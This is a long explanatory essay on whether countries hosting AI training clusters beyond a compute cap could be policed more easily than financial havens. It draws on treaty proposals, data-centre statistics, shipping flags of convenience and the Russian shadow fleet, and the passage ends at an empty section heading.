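# Are AI compute havens easier to police than financial havens?

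## What compute havens and financial havens are

A compute haven is a country where AI developers can run large computing clusters that other countries restrict. It might be outside an international agreement on AI, or it might have joined one but enforce the rules loosely. A financial haven is a country or territory that offers outsiders secrecy, low tax or light regulation for their money. Financial havens are well established, but compute havens in the full sense do not exist yet, because no agreement so far limits the size of a cluster or training run. People who work on AI regulation compare the two to learn whether a ban on the largest AI projects would push them abroad, as taxes on private wealth push money abroad.

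### Compute, chips and caps

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data; inference is running the trained model to answer users' requests. Both mostly use AI chips, which are processors specialised for the work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts chips as one cluster even when they are far apart, but notes that developers usually keep them together in a large data centre because communication over a distance reduces efficiency. Distributed training is training one model on chips at several sites, which exchange updates over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025)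 gives the example of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips split among twenty data centres.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP its chips perform. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research organisation's public database of AI data centres, defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

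A compute cap is a limit set by law or treaty on the size of clusters or training runs. The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

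Other proposals are much looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the draft treaty with three of them, one capped at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, so a haven would need to host a much larger cluster for a developer to break it in a reasonable time. If the chips run at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. The same cluster would need more than three years for 10^27, whereas a million H100-equivalents would need about twelve days.

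Caps differ from the compute thresholds already in law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) discusses two, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. A developer whose model crossed such a threshold took on extra duties, such as providing information to the government, but could still train the model.

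### How large the sites are

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Nvidia's specifications that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, so a gigawatt (1,000 MW) can power roughly a million. This conversion is approximate because some chips do more work per watt than others, but it fits individual sites fairly well. Epoch AI projected that two of the largest data centres would have about 0.8 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and both now have around a gigawatt of capacity.

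A data centre's power can mean either its IT power or its facility power, and confusing the two produces errors of a third or so. IT power is what the computing equipment needs. Facility power also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts it at about 1.3 times IT power. On that basis, a cluster whose equipment needs 10 MW would need a 13 MW connection.

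The largest AI data centre now operating is Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI infers many of its figures from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures are for capacity, so a site may draw less power on a given day.

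Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion in capital per gigawatt of IT power, roughly two thirds of it for computing hardware. At that rate, a 10 MW cluster costs about $380 million. Many companies and nearly all governments could raise that much, though few companies could pay for another New Carlisle.

### What a compute haven would offer

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries adopt a cap, and a developer wants to train a model above it. A compute haven would offer the developer a legal place to do so, along with electricity, land, a fibre-optic connection and a government willing to turn inspectors away. The customer could be a company from a country that observes the cap, or another government that would rather have the work done elsewhere. In return, the host would get investment, fees and perhaps early access to the model.

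The most obvious candidate for a compute haven is a non-party, a state that has not joined the agreement. The treaty doesn't bind it, so other states have no treaty right to inspect its data centres and must rely on what they can observe from outside or withhold from it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have parties deny non-parties the AI chips and chip-making capacity that could contribute to superintelligence, and try to dissuade or prevent work towards superintelligence on non-party territory. A state that joins but ignores violations on its territory poses a different problem, because it has accepted inspections on paper and the other parties can hold it to that commitment if they find out.

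Distance from customers would matter little to the developer. Heather West, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media (2026) that training can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity, because no user is waiting for an answer, and that the developer can then deploy the finished model closer to its customers. The finished model is also easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues group trained models with data and algorithms as intangible goods that are inherently hard to control. If a cap held in every country but one, the others would therefore still be exposed to models trained there.

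How serious this is depends on what the cap is for. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so on their view one successful training run in one haven would mean the agreement had failed. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years before the next closest actor did. Someone who wants a cap for a more modest reason, such as slowing job losses, could tolerate some leakage, as a tax authority tolerates some evasion. Even if compute havens are easier to police than financial havens, they may not be easy enough to police for a cap that has to hold every time.

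None of this has happened, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The closest thing to a restriction at present is US export controls, which determine whether a data centre abroad can obtain the most advanced chips. US policy on this changes often enough that *Morgan Lewis' Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, treats political trends as more important than the rules.

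Some of the infrastructure is nevertheless already being built. In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago signed agreements with American technology companies that clear the way for data centres there, and GZERO Media likens the efforts of such small countries to their earlier competition for banks and offshore finance. Malaysia is much further along. Epoch AI estimates that one site there, DayOne Nusajaya, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, which would have made it one of the largest in the world two years earlier. Neither country is a compute haven in the sense used here, because there is no cap for developers to escape. But they show that a small or middle-sized state can attract this kind of investment without offering an exemption from a cap.

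### How a financial haven works

A dentist in Lyon who wants to hide her savings from the French tax office might pay an agent to register a company in the British Virgin Islands. A trust in Jersey would hold the company's shares, and the company would open a bank account in Singapore. In the classic form, the bank knows only about the company, the company's register lists only the trust, and only the trustee and the agent know about the dentist. A suspicious French investigator has to get answers from three foreign jurisdictions, in the right order, before the dentist moves the money. Governments have responded with automatic exchange of information, under which banks report foreigners' accounts and governments pass the reports to the owners' home tax authorities.

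A dentist in Lyon can use a financial haven such as the British Virgin Islands without leaving home, and hardly anything physical has to be in the haven itself. The Cato Institute, a think tank that defends such jurisdictions and counts between two and four dozen successful ones, argues that they use their legal systems to compete for the legal residence of businesses, whereas American states compete for employers who will be physically present. A compute haven would have to attract both legal residence and physical presence. The chips need a site and a power supply, but the company that owns them can be registered anywhere.

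Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expects AI firms to combine compute havens with financial havens. In his example, a holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm and runs it in a data centre leased in Brazil, on data bought in a fourth country. It sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Inspectors could visit only the data centre, and they would not necessarily learn there who was behind the operation.

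### What policing involves

Whether a haven is easy to police depends on which part of the job one has in mind. Policing consists of five tasks:

1. Finding the asset. For money this means learning that an account exists, and for compute it means locating the cluster.
2. Identifying its owner and user, who are often different parties. AI companies rent much of their compute, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret.
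3. Limiting its movement. Banks can block a transfer. For hardware, governments look for a chokepoint, a stage of supply run by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others.
4. Applying pressure to the host government, the owner or their suppliers, for example through sanctions.
5. Checking that the forbidden activity has stopped. A cluster that is training a prohibited model may look from outside just like one that is answering users' questions, and a data centre can do both at once.

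The same haven can make one of these tasks easy and another hard. For example, Epoch AI can estimate DayOne Nusajaya's computing power but lists neither an owner nor a user for it, although nobody accuses its operators of anything. Nussbaum similarly notes that merchant ships are huge and easy to track, yet their owners register them in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules.

The literature on AI agreements covers the five tasks unevenly. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping new chips out of uncontrolled hands, detecting hidden capacity, and preventing misuse of the chips under control. These correspond roughly to the third, first and fifth tasks. They set aside legal and sovereignty problems and do not discuss what governments should do after detecting a violation. A finding that enforcement is technically feasible in their sense is therefore little evidence that governments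 could successfully pressure an unwilling host, and a haven would resist that pressure.

The claim under debate is that, with comparable political effort, governments that have agreed on a compute cap could stop a developer from using a forbidden frontier-scale cluster in a compute haven more reliably than governments can now stop their residents from hiding money in financial havens. "Frontier-scale" means large enough to train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The restriction to this scale matters because, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out, many proposals for regulating compute assume that such training needs large clusters that governments can detect. Nussbaum thinks that illicit AI in general will be no easier to control than illicit money. His example is a firm that uses an existing model to write election misinformation,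 which takes far less hardware than training a frontier model, and he expects capable models to become smaller and cheaper. Even if he is right about that firm, the claim about frontier clusters could still be true.

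## The case that physical scale makes compute havens easier to police

People who expect compute havens to be easier to police than financial havens point to the physical hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain. They do not compare compute with money. By the same criteria, compute is much easier to detect than bank deposits and its supply is much more concentrated, but its advantage in excludability and quantifiability is smaller than it first appears.

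### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, the largest AI clusters drew dozens of megawatts, in buildings that could cover several football fields. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 MW in 2023, so an investigator would have begun with a short list. The largest sites have since grown to around a gigawatt, which makes them even easier to spot. A bank deposit, by contrast, is only an entry in a bank's records, whatever its size, and a tax inspector normally learns of it from the bank, the owner or a leak.

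Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip that is busy with one user's work also can't do another's at the same time. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them once they are public, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But money shares both of compute's properties, since a bank can freeze an account and an owner can spend each euro only once. Compute is easier to police mainly before delivery, when a few suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas a depositor turned away by one bank can try another. Once the chips are in a haven, the operator and the host government control who uses them, and they are the people a coalition would want to stop.

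Compute is quantifiable, which means officials can measure, report and verify it. They can count chips and look up each chip model's speed, memory and bandwidth, so they can write a cap as a number. Money is even easier to count, but outsiders can estimate a site's compute from its power and cooling equipment, whereas they can learn nothing about a bank's balances by looking at its building.

One or a few firms dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. For example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Banks don't depend on a comparable supply chain, and almost any state can license one. The nearest equivalent is the group of American banks that clear dollar payments, which gives the United States some leverage over banks abroad, but a haven can take deposits in other currencies.

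These properties do not carry over from the hardware to the models trained on it. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four, but they rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability. Governments would therefore have to act before a forbidden training run ended, because afterwards they would be looking for a file, which is at least as easy to hide as a bank deposit.

### From seeing a cluster to stopping it

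The argument for easy policing has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of AI chips working together.
2. That many chips leave traces that other governments can observe without the host's consent.
3. AI chips and the machines that make them come from so few suppliers that a coalition can deny them to a non-party.
4. A coalition that knows where a forbidden cluster is can and will shut it down.

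If all four are true, a coalition can find and stop a frontier-scale cluster in a compute haven. Many statements of the case go quickly from the traces to this conclusion, but being able to see a cluster doesn't establish that anyone can or will shut it down.

The growth in training compute is evidence that frontier training needs great scale. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on bigger clusters, because bigger training runs reliably gave them better models.

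*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to look for traces of an unauthorised data centre without the host's permission, and ways to evade each one.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Cooling units, waste heat, deliveries of equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
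| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need | Use older chips, or make chips locally |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Employ few people and keep them isolated |

The methods work better together, because burying a data centre does not hide the import of its chips. The exception is financial intelligence, because shell companies defeat investigators there just as they do in tax cases. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates based on energy use may catch only large violations, but this matters little for frontier-scale clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

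Researchers who argue that clusters can be detected offer much less on how to shut one down. Wasil and colleagues leave the response to a violation for future work. Sastry and colleagues treat visibility and enforcement as separate capacities, and their most distinctive ideas for enforcement are technical. Chips could be designed to network with no more than an approved number of others, to stop working unless a regulator renewed a digital licence, or to start a large training run only after several parties had approved it. These controls would be very well suited to policing havens because they would stay with the chip wherever it went and whoever owned it. But Sastry and colleagues call them highly speculative. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, knew of no significant progress towards them. They expected versions that could withstand a competent state to take another two to five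 years, plus the time needed to make new chips or retrofit old ones.

The remaining option is pressure by governments, and its advocates usually cite nuclear controls as the precedent. Enriching uranium, like training a model, requires a scarce physical input and an expensive plant, and governments have tracked uranium and enrichment plants for decades through export controls, accounting and inspections. Chips look easier to control because fewer companies make them. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, while some stages of the chip supply chain have a single company. But chips look harder to stop at a border, because they emit no radiation for guards to detect.

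The nuclear record is good but imperfect, and its failures are the cases most like a compute haven. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. The precedent therefore suggests that a coalition can keep the number of havens small, but it is weak evidence that a coalition can keep the number at zero.

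### How MIRI would deal with non-parties

The most detailed plan for moving from detection to shutdown comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose Technical Governance Team includes Scher and his co-authors. Critics of their draft treaty objected that superintelligence could still emerge in countries that didn't join. MIRI replied that a coalition led by the United States and China could slow such projects from outside, detect them and, if necessary, disrupt them.

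The coalition would begin with the embargo on chips and chip-making equipment in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its members would be stricter about equipment than about chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make new ones for much longer. Even a member would need unanimous approval from the coalition's Executive Council to buy equipment, in case it built up an industry and then withdrew. Non-members might still rent chips located in member countries, but inspectors would check what those chips were running.

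A country outside the draft treaty would keep its existing chips, but MIRI expects this stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete. Wear seems more dependable than obsolescence, because the treaty would also restrict research into better chips, and a chip becomes obsolete only when better ones exist. An old chip that still works can also contribute to a training run above a fixed cap, even if no business would pay to use it.

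The restrictions on people would reach further than those on hardware. Member countries would forbid their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or equipping prohibited research anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues want to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each member country involved would have to prevent its own part of the work. Under MIRI's proposal, researchers who moved to a non-member country would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund safer research jobs at home so that a haven would have to pay more to attract them. Anyone inside a haven who reported a forbidden project could claim asylum in a member country.

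To find such projects, parties would share satellite images, intercepted communications and whistleblowers' reports. The draft encourages parties to watch non-parties but does not oblige them to, on the assumption that any state afraid of superintelligence will watch them anyway. Non-parties would not have to accept the treaty's challenge inspections, which require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours.

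If a non-party were working towards superintelligence, the coalition would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there were no time for them, the draft would allow members to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the cluster or destroy the hardware by military force. Members would need credible evidence, and their action would have to be necessary and proportionate. They would also have to say publicly what would make them stop, and could not use the operation to annex territory or change a regime. Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article concerns armed attack, so many governments would dispute its use against a data centre that had not been used in one.

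The plan ultimately relies on force to stop a data centre that has been detected. Physical scale helps here because a data centre, unlike a bank deposit, can be attacked. But much of the plan's strength comes from the extreme measures it would allow to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. No government treats tax evasion that way. Financial havens would also be easier to police if governments were willing to bomb banks' servers. A fair comparison has to assume roughly equal political effort. With the effort governments now put into tax enforcement, a coalition would have the embargo and the sanctions but probably not the air strikes.

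### Why partial membership might be enough

MIRI does not think that every country has to join. A handful of countries control the design and manufacture of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and if those countries joined, a country outside the coalition would find it extremely hard to build its own modern chip industry. Most of the countries that already own many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, so the coalition could pressure them to join. It could also offer them access to its supervised clusters for permitted uses, technical assistance and help with the cost of monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that refused, so companies there would lose customers.

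So the coalition could do without most countries, but it would need the ones that already have the hardware, and MIRI calls their membership vital. Epoch AI put the Malaysian site, for example, at about 280,000 H100-equivalents. At half its peak speed, a cluster of that size could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and the loosest proposed cap, 10^27 FLOP, in about six weeks. If Malaysia stayed out, an embargo on new chips would come too late to stop the first forbidden training runs there, and the coalition would have to rely on pressure from the start.

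### What the holders concede

Even a harmless non-party costs the coalition money, because members must keep watching it. MIRI accepts that this burden would be heaviest at the start, when few members would have to watch many countries, and that it could discourage small states from joining. It expects the United States and China to pay for much of the early work. Members might also cheat by moving secret research to a non-party, which would undermine trust among the other members.

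MIRI worries about talent flight because few people can advance frontier AI, so a haven could gain a lot from hiring a handful of them. The threat of arrest might deter some researchers, but it would have little effect on those who had already left and did not intend to return.

Algorithmic progress is a more basic problem, because it weakens the premise that dangerous work needs great scale. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would restrict the research behind this trend, but a state outside the agreement could continue it. MIRI thinks that a state with few chips would need many years of such research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models keep needing more compute, even though any given capability needs less over time. That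 helps a government monitor the leading developers, but it doesn't help much if the cap is meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, because a haven can reach that level with less hardware every year.

Sastry and colleagues also expect that denying chips to a country will encourage it to smuggle them, use larger numbers of inferior ones, or build a separate supply chain. They list "regulatory flight", the movement of work to less regulated jurisdictions, as an open research question, and suggest that customers may prefer the data centres least able to monitor them. Their paper is good evidence that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, but they do not claim to have solved the problem of havens.

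A government that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may decide to try. MIRI concedes that other states, if they had chips of their own and doubted that sabotage would work, might then abandon the agreement and join the race. Finance has no real parallel, since governments keep taxing income even when some people get away with hiding their savings.

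## The case that visible assets still escape regulation

Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst for New York State, expects AI companies to avoid regulation much as rich people avoid tax, by spreading their business over so many countries that none can regulate all of it. He thinks needing hardware would not prevent this, because rich people already hide their ownership of physical things. In one of his examples, an oligarch owns a yacht in Sardinia and a flat in Miami through a trust and a string of offshore companies, so anybody can photograph the yacht but can't tell from the photograph who owns it.

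### A business in five countries

In Nussbaum's AI example, the chain runs from a holding company in Bermuda to a shell company in Guernsey. The firm behind it wants to sell election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, which the firm's home country may forbid. The Irish company licenses a text model, as it would to any customer. The data seller works in a country with few privacy rules, so it probably breaks none. The owner of the Brazilian data centre leases machines to a foreign company and may not know what they are running, and a bank in Guernsey receives what looks like payment for a service. Each step could be legal in the country where it happens. To prove the whole scheme illegal, an investigator would need records from all five countries, some of which earn money from this kind of business.

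He expects governments to compete for such business, as American states already do. Delaware attracts companies, South Dakota attracts trusts, and Wyoming attracts people who want a low-tax residence. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, thinks that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that high stakes and conflicting interests will make this difficult. Countries outside the clubs would then be the obvious places for a business to put activities that the rules restrict.

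The chain hides the owner and the profits much better than it protects the computers. To stop the work, the Brazilian authorities would have to know what the machines were doing and switch them off, but they wouldn't have to know who was paid in Guernsey. The misinformation firm could rent a few machines elsewhere the next day, but a developer training a frontier model could not move that quickly, because few sites are large enough and a new one costs billions of dollars. So for a frontier-scale cluster, the chain mainly makes it harder to punish the owner, which matters if governments want to deter others.

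Nussbaum proposes that governments enlist large technology companies to check their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, though he warns that the whole effort may not work very well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such checks straightforward for a single cloud provider. But a customer turned away by one provider can divide the work among several others, or go to another country.

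### Flags of convenience

Nussbaum's best evidence comes from shipping. On the high seas a merchant ship is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and countries with open registries let foreign-owned ships fly their flags, which critics call flags of convenience. A Greek owner can therefore choose Liberian rules on safety, tax and working conditions for a ship that never visits Liberia. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can choose the law for something as visible as a ship, AI systems will be even harder to constrain.

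Most of the world's shipping works this way. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a United Nations statistics page, reports that at the start of 2026 Liberia had 447 million deadweight tonnes (the weight its ships can carry) on its register, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45% of the world total. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%. Greek companies own more tonnage than any other country's, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 that fly Liberia's.

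Shipbuilding is also highly concentrated. According to UNCTAD, shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the tonnage completed in 2025. This concentration has not stopped shipowners from choosing their regulators, yet advocates of compute caps rely heavily on a similar concentration among chip suppliers. Having few suppliers limits buyers only if the suppliers' governments choose to restrict sales, and a buyer who cannot get a new ship can often buy an old one.

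However, choosing a flag has not let most shipowners escape the law. Port authorities can inspect any foreign ship that calls, whatever its flag, and neighbouring countries pool their results to rank the flags. Owners who want to avoid delays therefore have a reason to pick a flag with a good record. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each have at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, which include inspection results and the ratification of international conventions. The International Chamber of Shipping, which compiles the table, represents shipowners, so it has an interest in making these flags look respectable. The port authorities' own rankings are more mixed. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reports that Panama remained on the middle "grey" list of the mainly European group of port authorities but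 on the top "white" list of the group for Asia and the Pacific. Even so, these results are far from the race to the bottom that Nussbaum predicts, in large part because of port inspections.

### What sanctions did to the shadow fleet

The shadow fleet is a harder test, because its owners are trying to evade the rules and have the support of a powerful government. It consists of ageing, poorly insured tankers that carry sanctioned oil, most of it from Russia. In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies barred their shipowners and insurers from carrying or insuring Russian crude sold above a set price. Russia and its customers responded by using tankers that had other owners and were insured elsewhere or not at all.

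Counts of the shadow fleet depend on how it is defined. Insurance Journal's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026) counts almost 1,500 tankers carrying Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil, while FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 shadow tankers, or 15–20% of the world's tanker fleet. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counts only 184 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026, 93% of them more than 15 years old. They carried 3.6 million barrels a day, which was about two thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports and 8% more than a year earlier.

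Western governments tried to strip these ships of their flags. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow tanker from their registers, and Panama removed almost two thirds of its own, according to Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026). WorldPorts (2025) reports that the registries of Comoros and Gabon shrank after Western governments sanctioned the company in the United Arab Emirates that ran them. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, says this kind of diplomacy has more effect than boarding ships, according to Channel 24's *Європі загрожує катастрофа через "тіньовий флот" Росії* (2026).

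But the owners found other flags. By September 2025, six registries that had listed no Russian oil tankers before the invasion of Ukraine had at least ten each, according to Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. More recently, owners have favoured Equatorial Guinea. KSE Institute found 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under its flag since December 2025, and 12 of them had already changed flags again.

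Other owners stopped registering their ships and falsely claimed a country's flag. They most often chose Malawi, which is landlocked and has no ship registry. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), counts 113 shadow tankers that used false flags in the first nine months of 2025. A false flag makes a ship legally stateless, which gives a foreign navy grounds to board it. In the first half of 2026, authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European and British waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*.

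The boardings partly worked. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, finds that the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 112 to 40 in the year to October 2026. Over the same period, the share of the fleet's Russian oil that travelled under Russia's own flag rose from 6% to 47%. European navies have been unwilling to board these ships as they do stateless ones, because that would mean a confrontation with Russia. The tanker Boracay, for example, lost two months' work after French forces intercepted it in September 2025, but in January it was back at sea under the Russian flag, renamed the Phoenix.

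RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* interpreted a slowdown in these transfers after January as a possible sign that Russia did not want to absorb the whole fleet. Only three ships joined in June, but FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) cites a count of 86 from the start of July to early October.

Insurance rules have had a partial effect too. They still apply to tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries, which Wickenden finds carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil in October 2026. Russia can insure other tankers itself, and 42% of the shadow tankers in KSE Institute's October count had Russian insurance. Some have no insurance that anyone can find. The Caroline Bezengi ran aground off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, and FleetLeaks puts the likely cost of the clean-up at $200–500 million. The ship's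 location was known, but its registered owner had already dissolved and no insurer came forward, so nobody could be made to pay.

Port inspectors find defects on shadow tankers but don't always take the ships out of service. HeadTopics' *Shadow Fleet Oil Tankers Surge Through Irish Waters Amid Rising Sanctions Risks* describes the Myra, a twenty-year-old tanker on which inspectors in four countries, including Russia, have found ten serious defects since 2020. The Myra was still sailing in late 2026, under a false Cameroonian flag.

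These measures cost shipowners money and made evasion more awkward, but they did not stop the trade. Wickenden reports that Russia's revenue from seaborne crude in October 2026 was the highest in records going back to January 2022. Higher prices explain much of that, because total export volumes barely changed from the month before, but a coalition that wanted to stop the trade would still have failed. The coalition succeeded against small countries that sell flags as a business and had little reason to quarrel with the West, but it had much less success once Russia put its own flag on the ships.

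### How a data centre differs from a ship

An owner can change a ship's flag without changing what the ship does or where it sails. After coming under sanctions, 72 of the tankers that eventually joined the Russian register had taken a new flag every three to four months on average. A data centre's owner can move the holding company from Bermuda to Guernsey, but the building remains under the law of the country where it stands. Registering the company elsewhere would still hide the owner, but if the host country gave in to foreign pressure, the owner would have to move the hardware or lose the use of it.

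A data centre also depends on one place for electricity and cooling, and on foreign suppliers for replacement chips. A tanker needs fuel and repairs, but it can get them in many ports. It can also remain useful for more than twenty years, far longer than MIRI expects an AI chip to, so a coalition would have to wait much longer for old tankers to go out of use than for a compute haven's equipment to do so.

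Being fixed in one place also helps a data centre's owner avoid foreign enforcement. A tanker has to leave home to earn money, so foreign inspectors and navies can reach it. After the British government said it would board shadow tankers in the English Channel, many began sailing west of Ireland instead. HeadTopics reports that 218 have passed through Irish waters in 2026, and that such traffic was up 193% on the same period of 2025. The detour made the tankers harder to board, but they still had to make the voyage. A data centre stays where it is, and its owner can send a finished model abroad over a cable. Port inspections keep large open registries fairly honest, but a compute haven would have no equivalent unless its government let inspectors in.

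The politics might be more favourable for a coalition on compute, however. According to KSE Institute, at least 30% of the oil on shadow tankers in October 2026 went to China and 15% to India, neither of which takes part in the Western sanctions. If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap, a small country that hosted a forbidden cluster would face pressure from both, and would probably have no customer as large as China to fall back on. Its position would be closer to that of Barbados or Palau than to Russia's. A haven protected by a major power would be much harder to police.

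### Mueller's objection

Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, argues that what people call AI is distributed computing, a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software that has been developing since the 1940s, rather than a separate thing for governments to regulate. Regulating it would therefore require controlling semiconductors, cloud services, the internet, data and software in general. Mueller thinks this is hardly feasible while states compete for power and none has authority over the whole system. He would oppose such controls even if they were feasible, because they would restrict free expression and competition and concentrate a great deal of power.

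His research group applied the argument to a pause in AI development after Anthropic called for governments to have that option. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes an earlier article by the group, which argues that even reliable detection would not help against "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power". The earlier article adds that an effective pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

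The point about uncooperative governments doesn't depend on Mueller's view of what AI is, and the experience with Russian tankers supports it. The claim about worldwide surveillance is weaker, because frontier training uses a small and specialised part of the world's computing equipment. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* estimates that the chips concerned were about one in 400,000 chips produced. Spending on AI has risen sharply since that 2024 estimate, but even a thousandfold increase in the share would make it only about a quarter of one per cent. Sastry and colleagues would therefore limit regulation to industrial-scale computing and leave phones, laptops and ordinary office servers alone.

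Mueller's case is stronger for what happens inside a large data centre. Ansari points out that power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody has published an error rate for attempts to do so. Software using data from inside the data centre has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but that result assumes a cooperative cloud provider, and no one has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. A coalition looking at a haven from outside might therefore have to restrict large clusters in general, including some used for weather forecasts.

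A cap's effect on ordinary computing also depends on where governments set it. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would affect only the owners of very large clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover someone who owns seventeen H100s, so Mueller's warning about control of computing in general applies much more to it than to the looser proposals.

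## How well financial havens are policed in practice

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that owners failed to report 90–95% of offshore financial wealth to their tax authorities in 2007–08. Since then more than 100 governments have begun to exchange bank data automatically, and in Denmark, where researchers have unusually detailed evidence, this has closed about 70% of the gap. Nussbaum's analogy with tax avoidance works only if offshore money still largely escapes control, and people who expect compute to be easier to police often assume this too. Anyone who claims that compute havens would be easier to police therefore has to compare them with a system that works fairly well, at least for a rich country with a competent tax office.

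### What happened when governments had to ask

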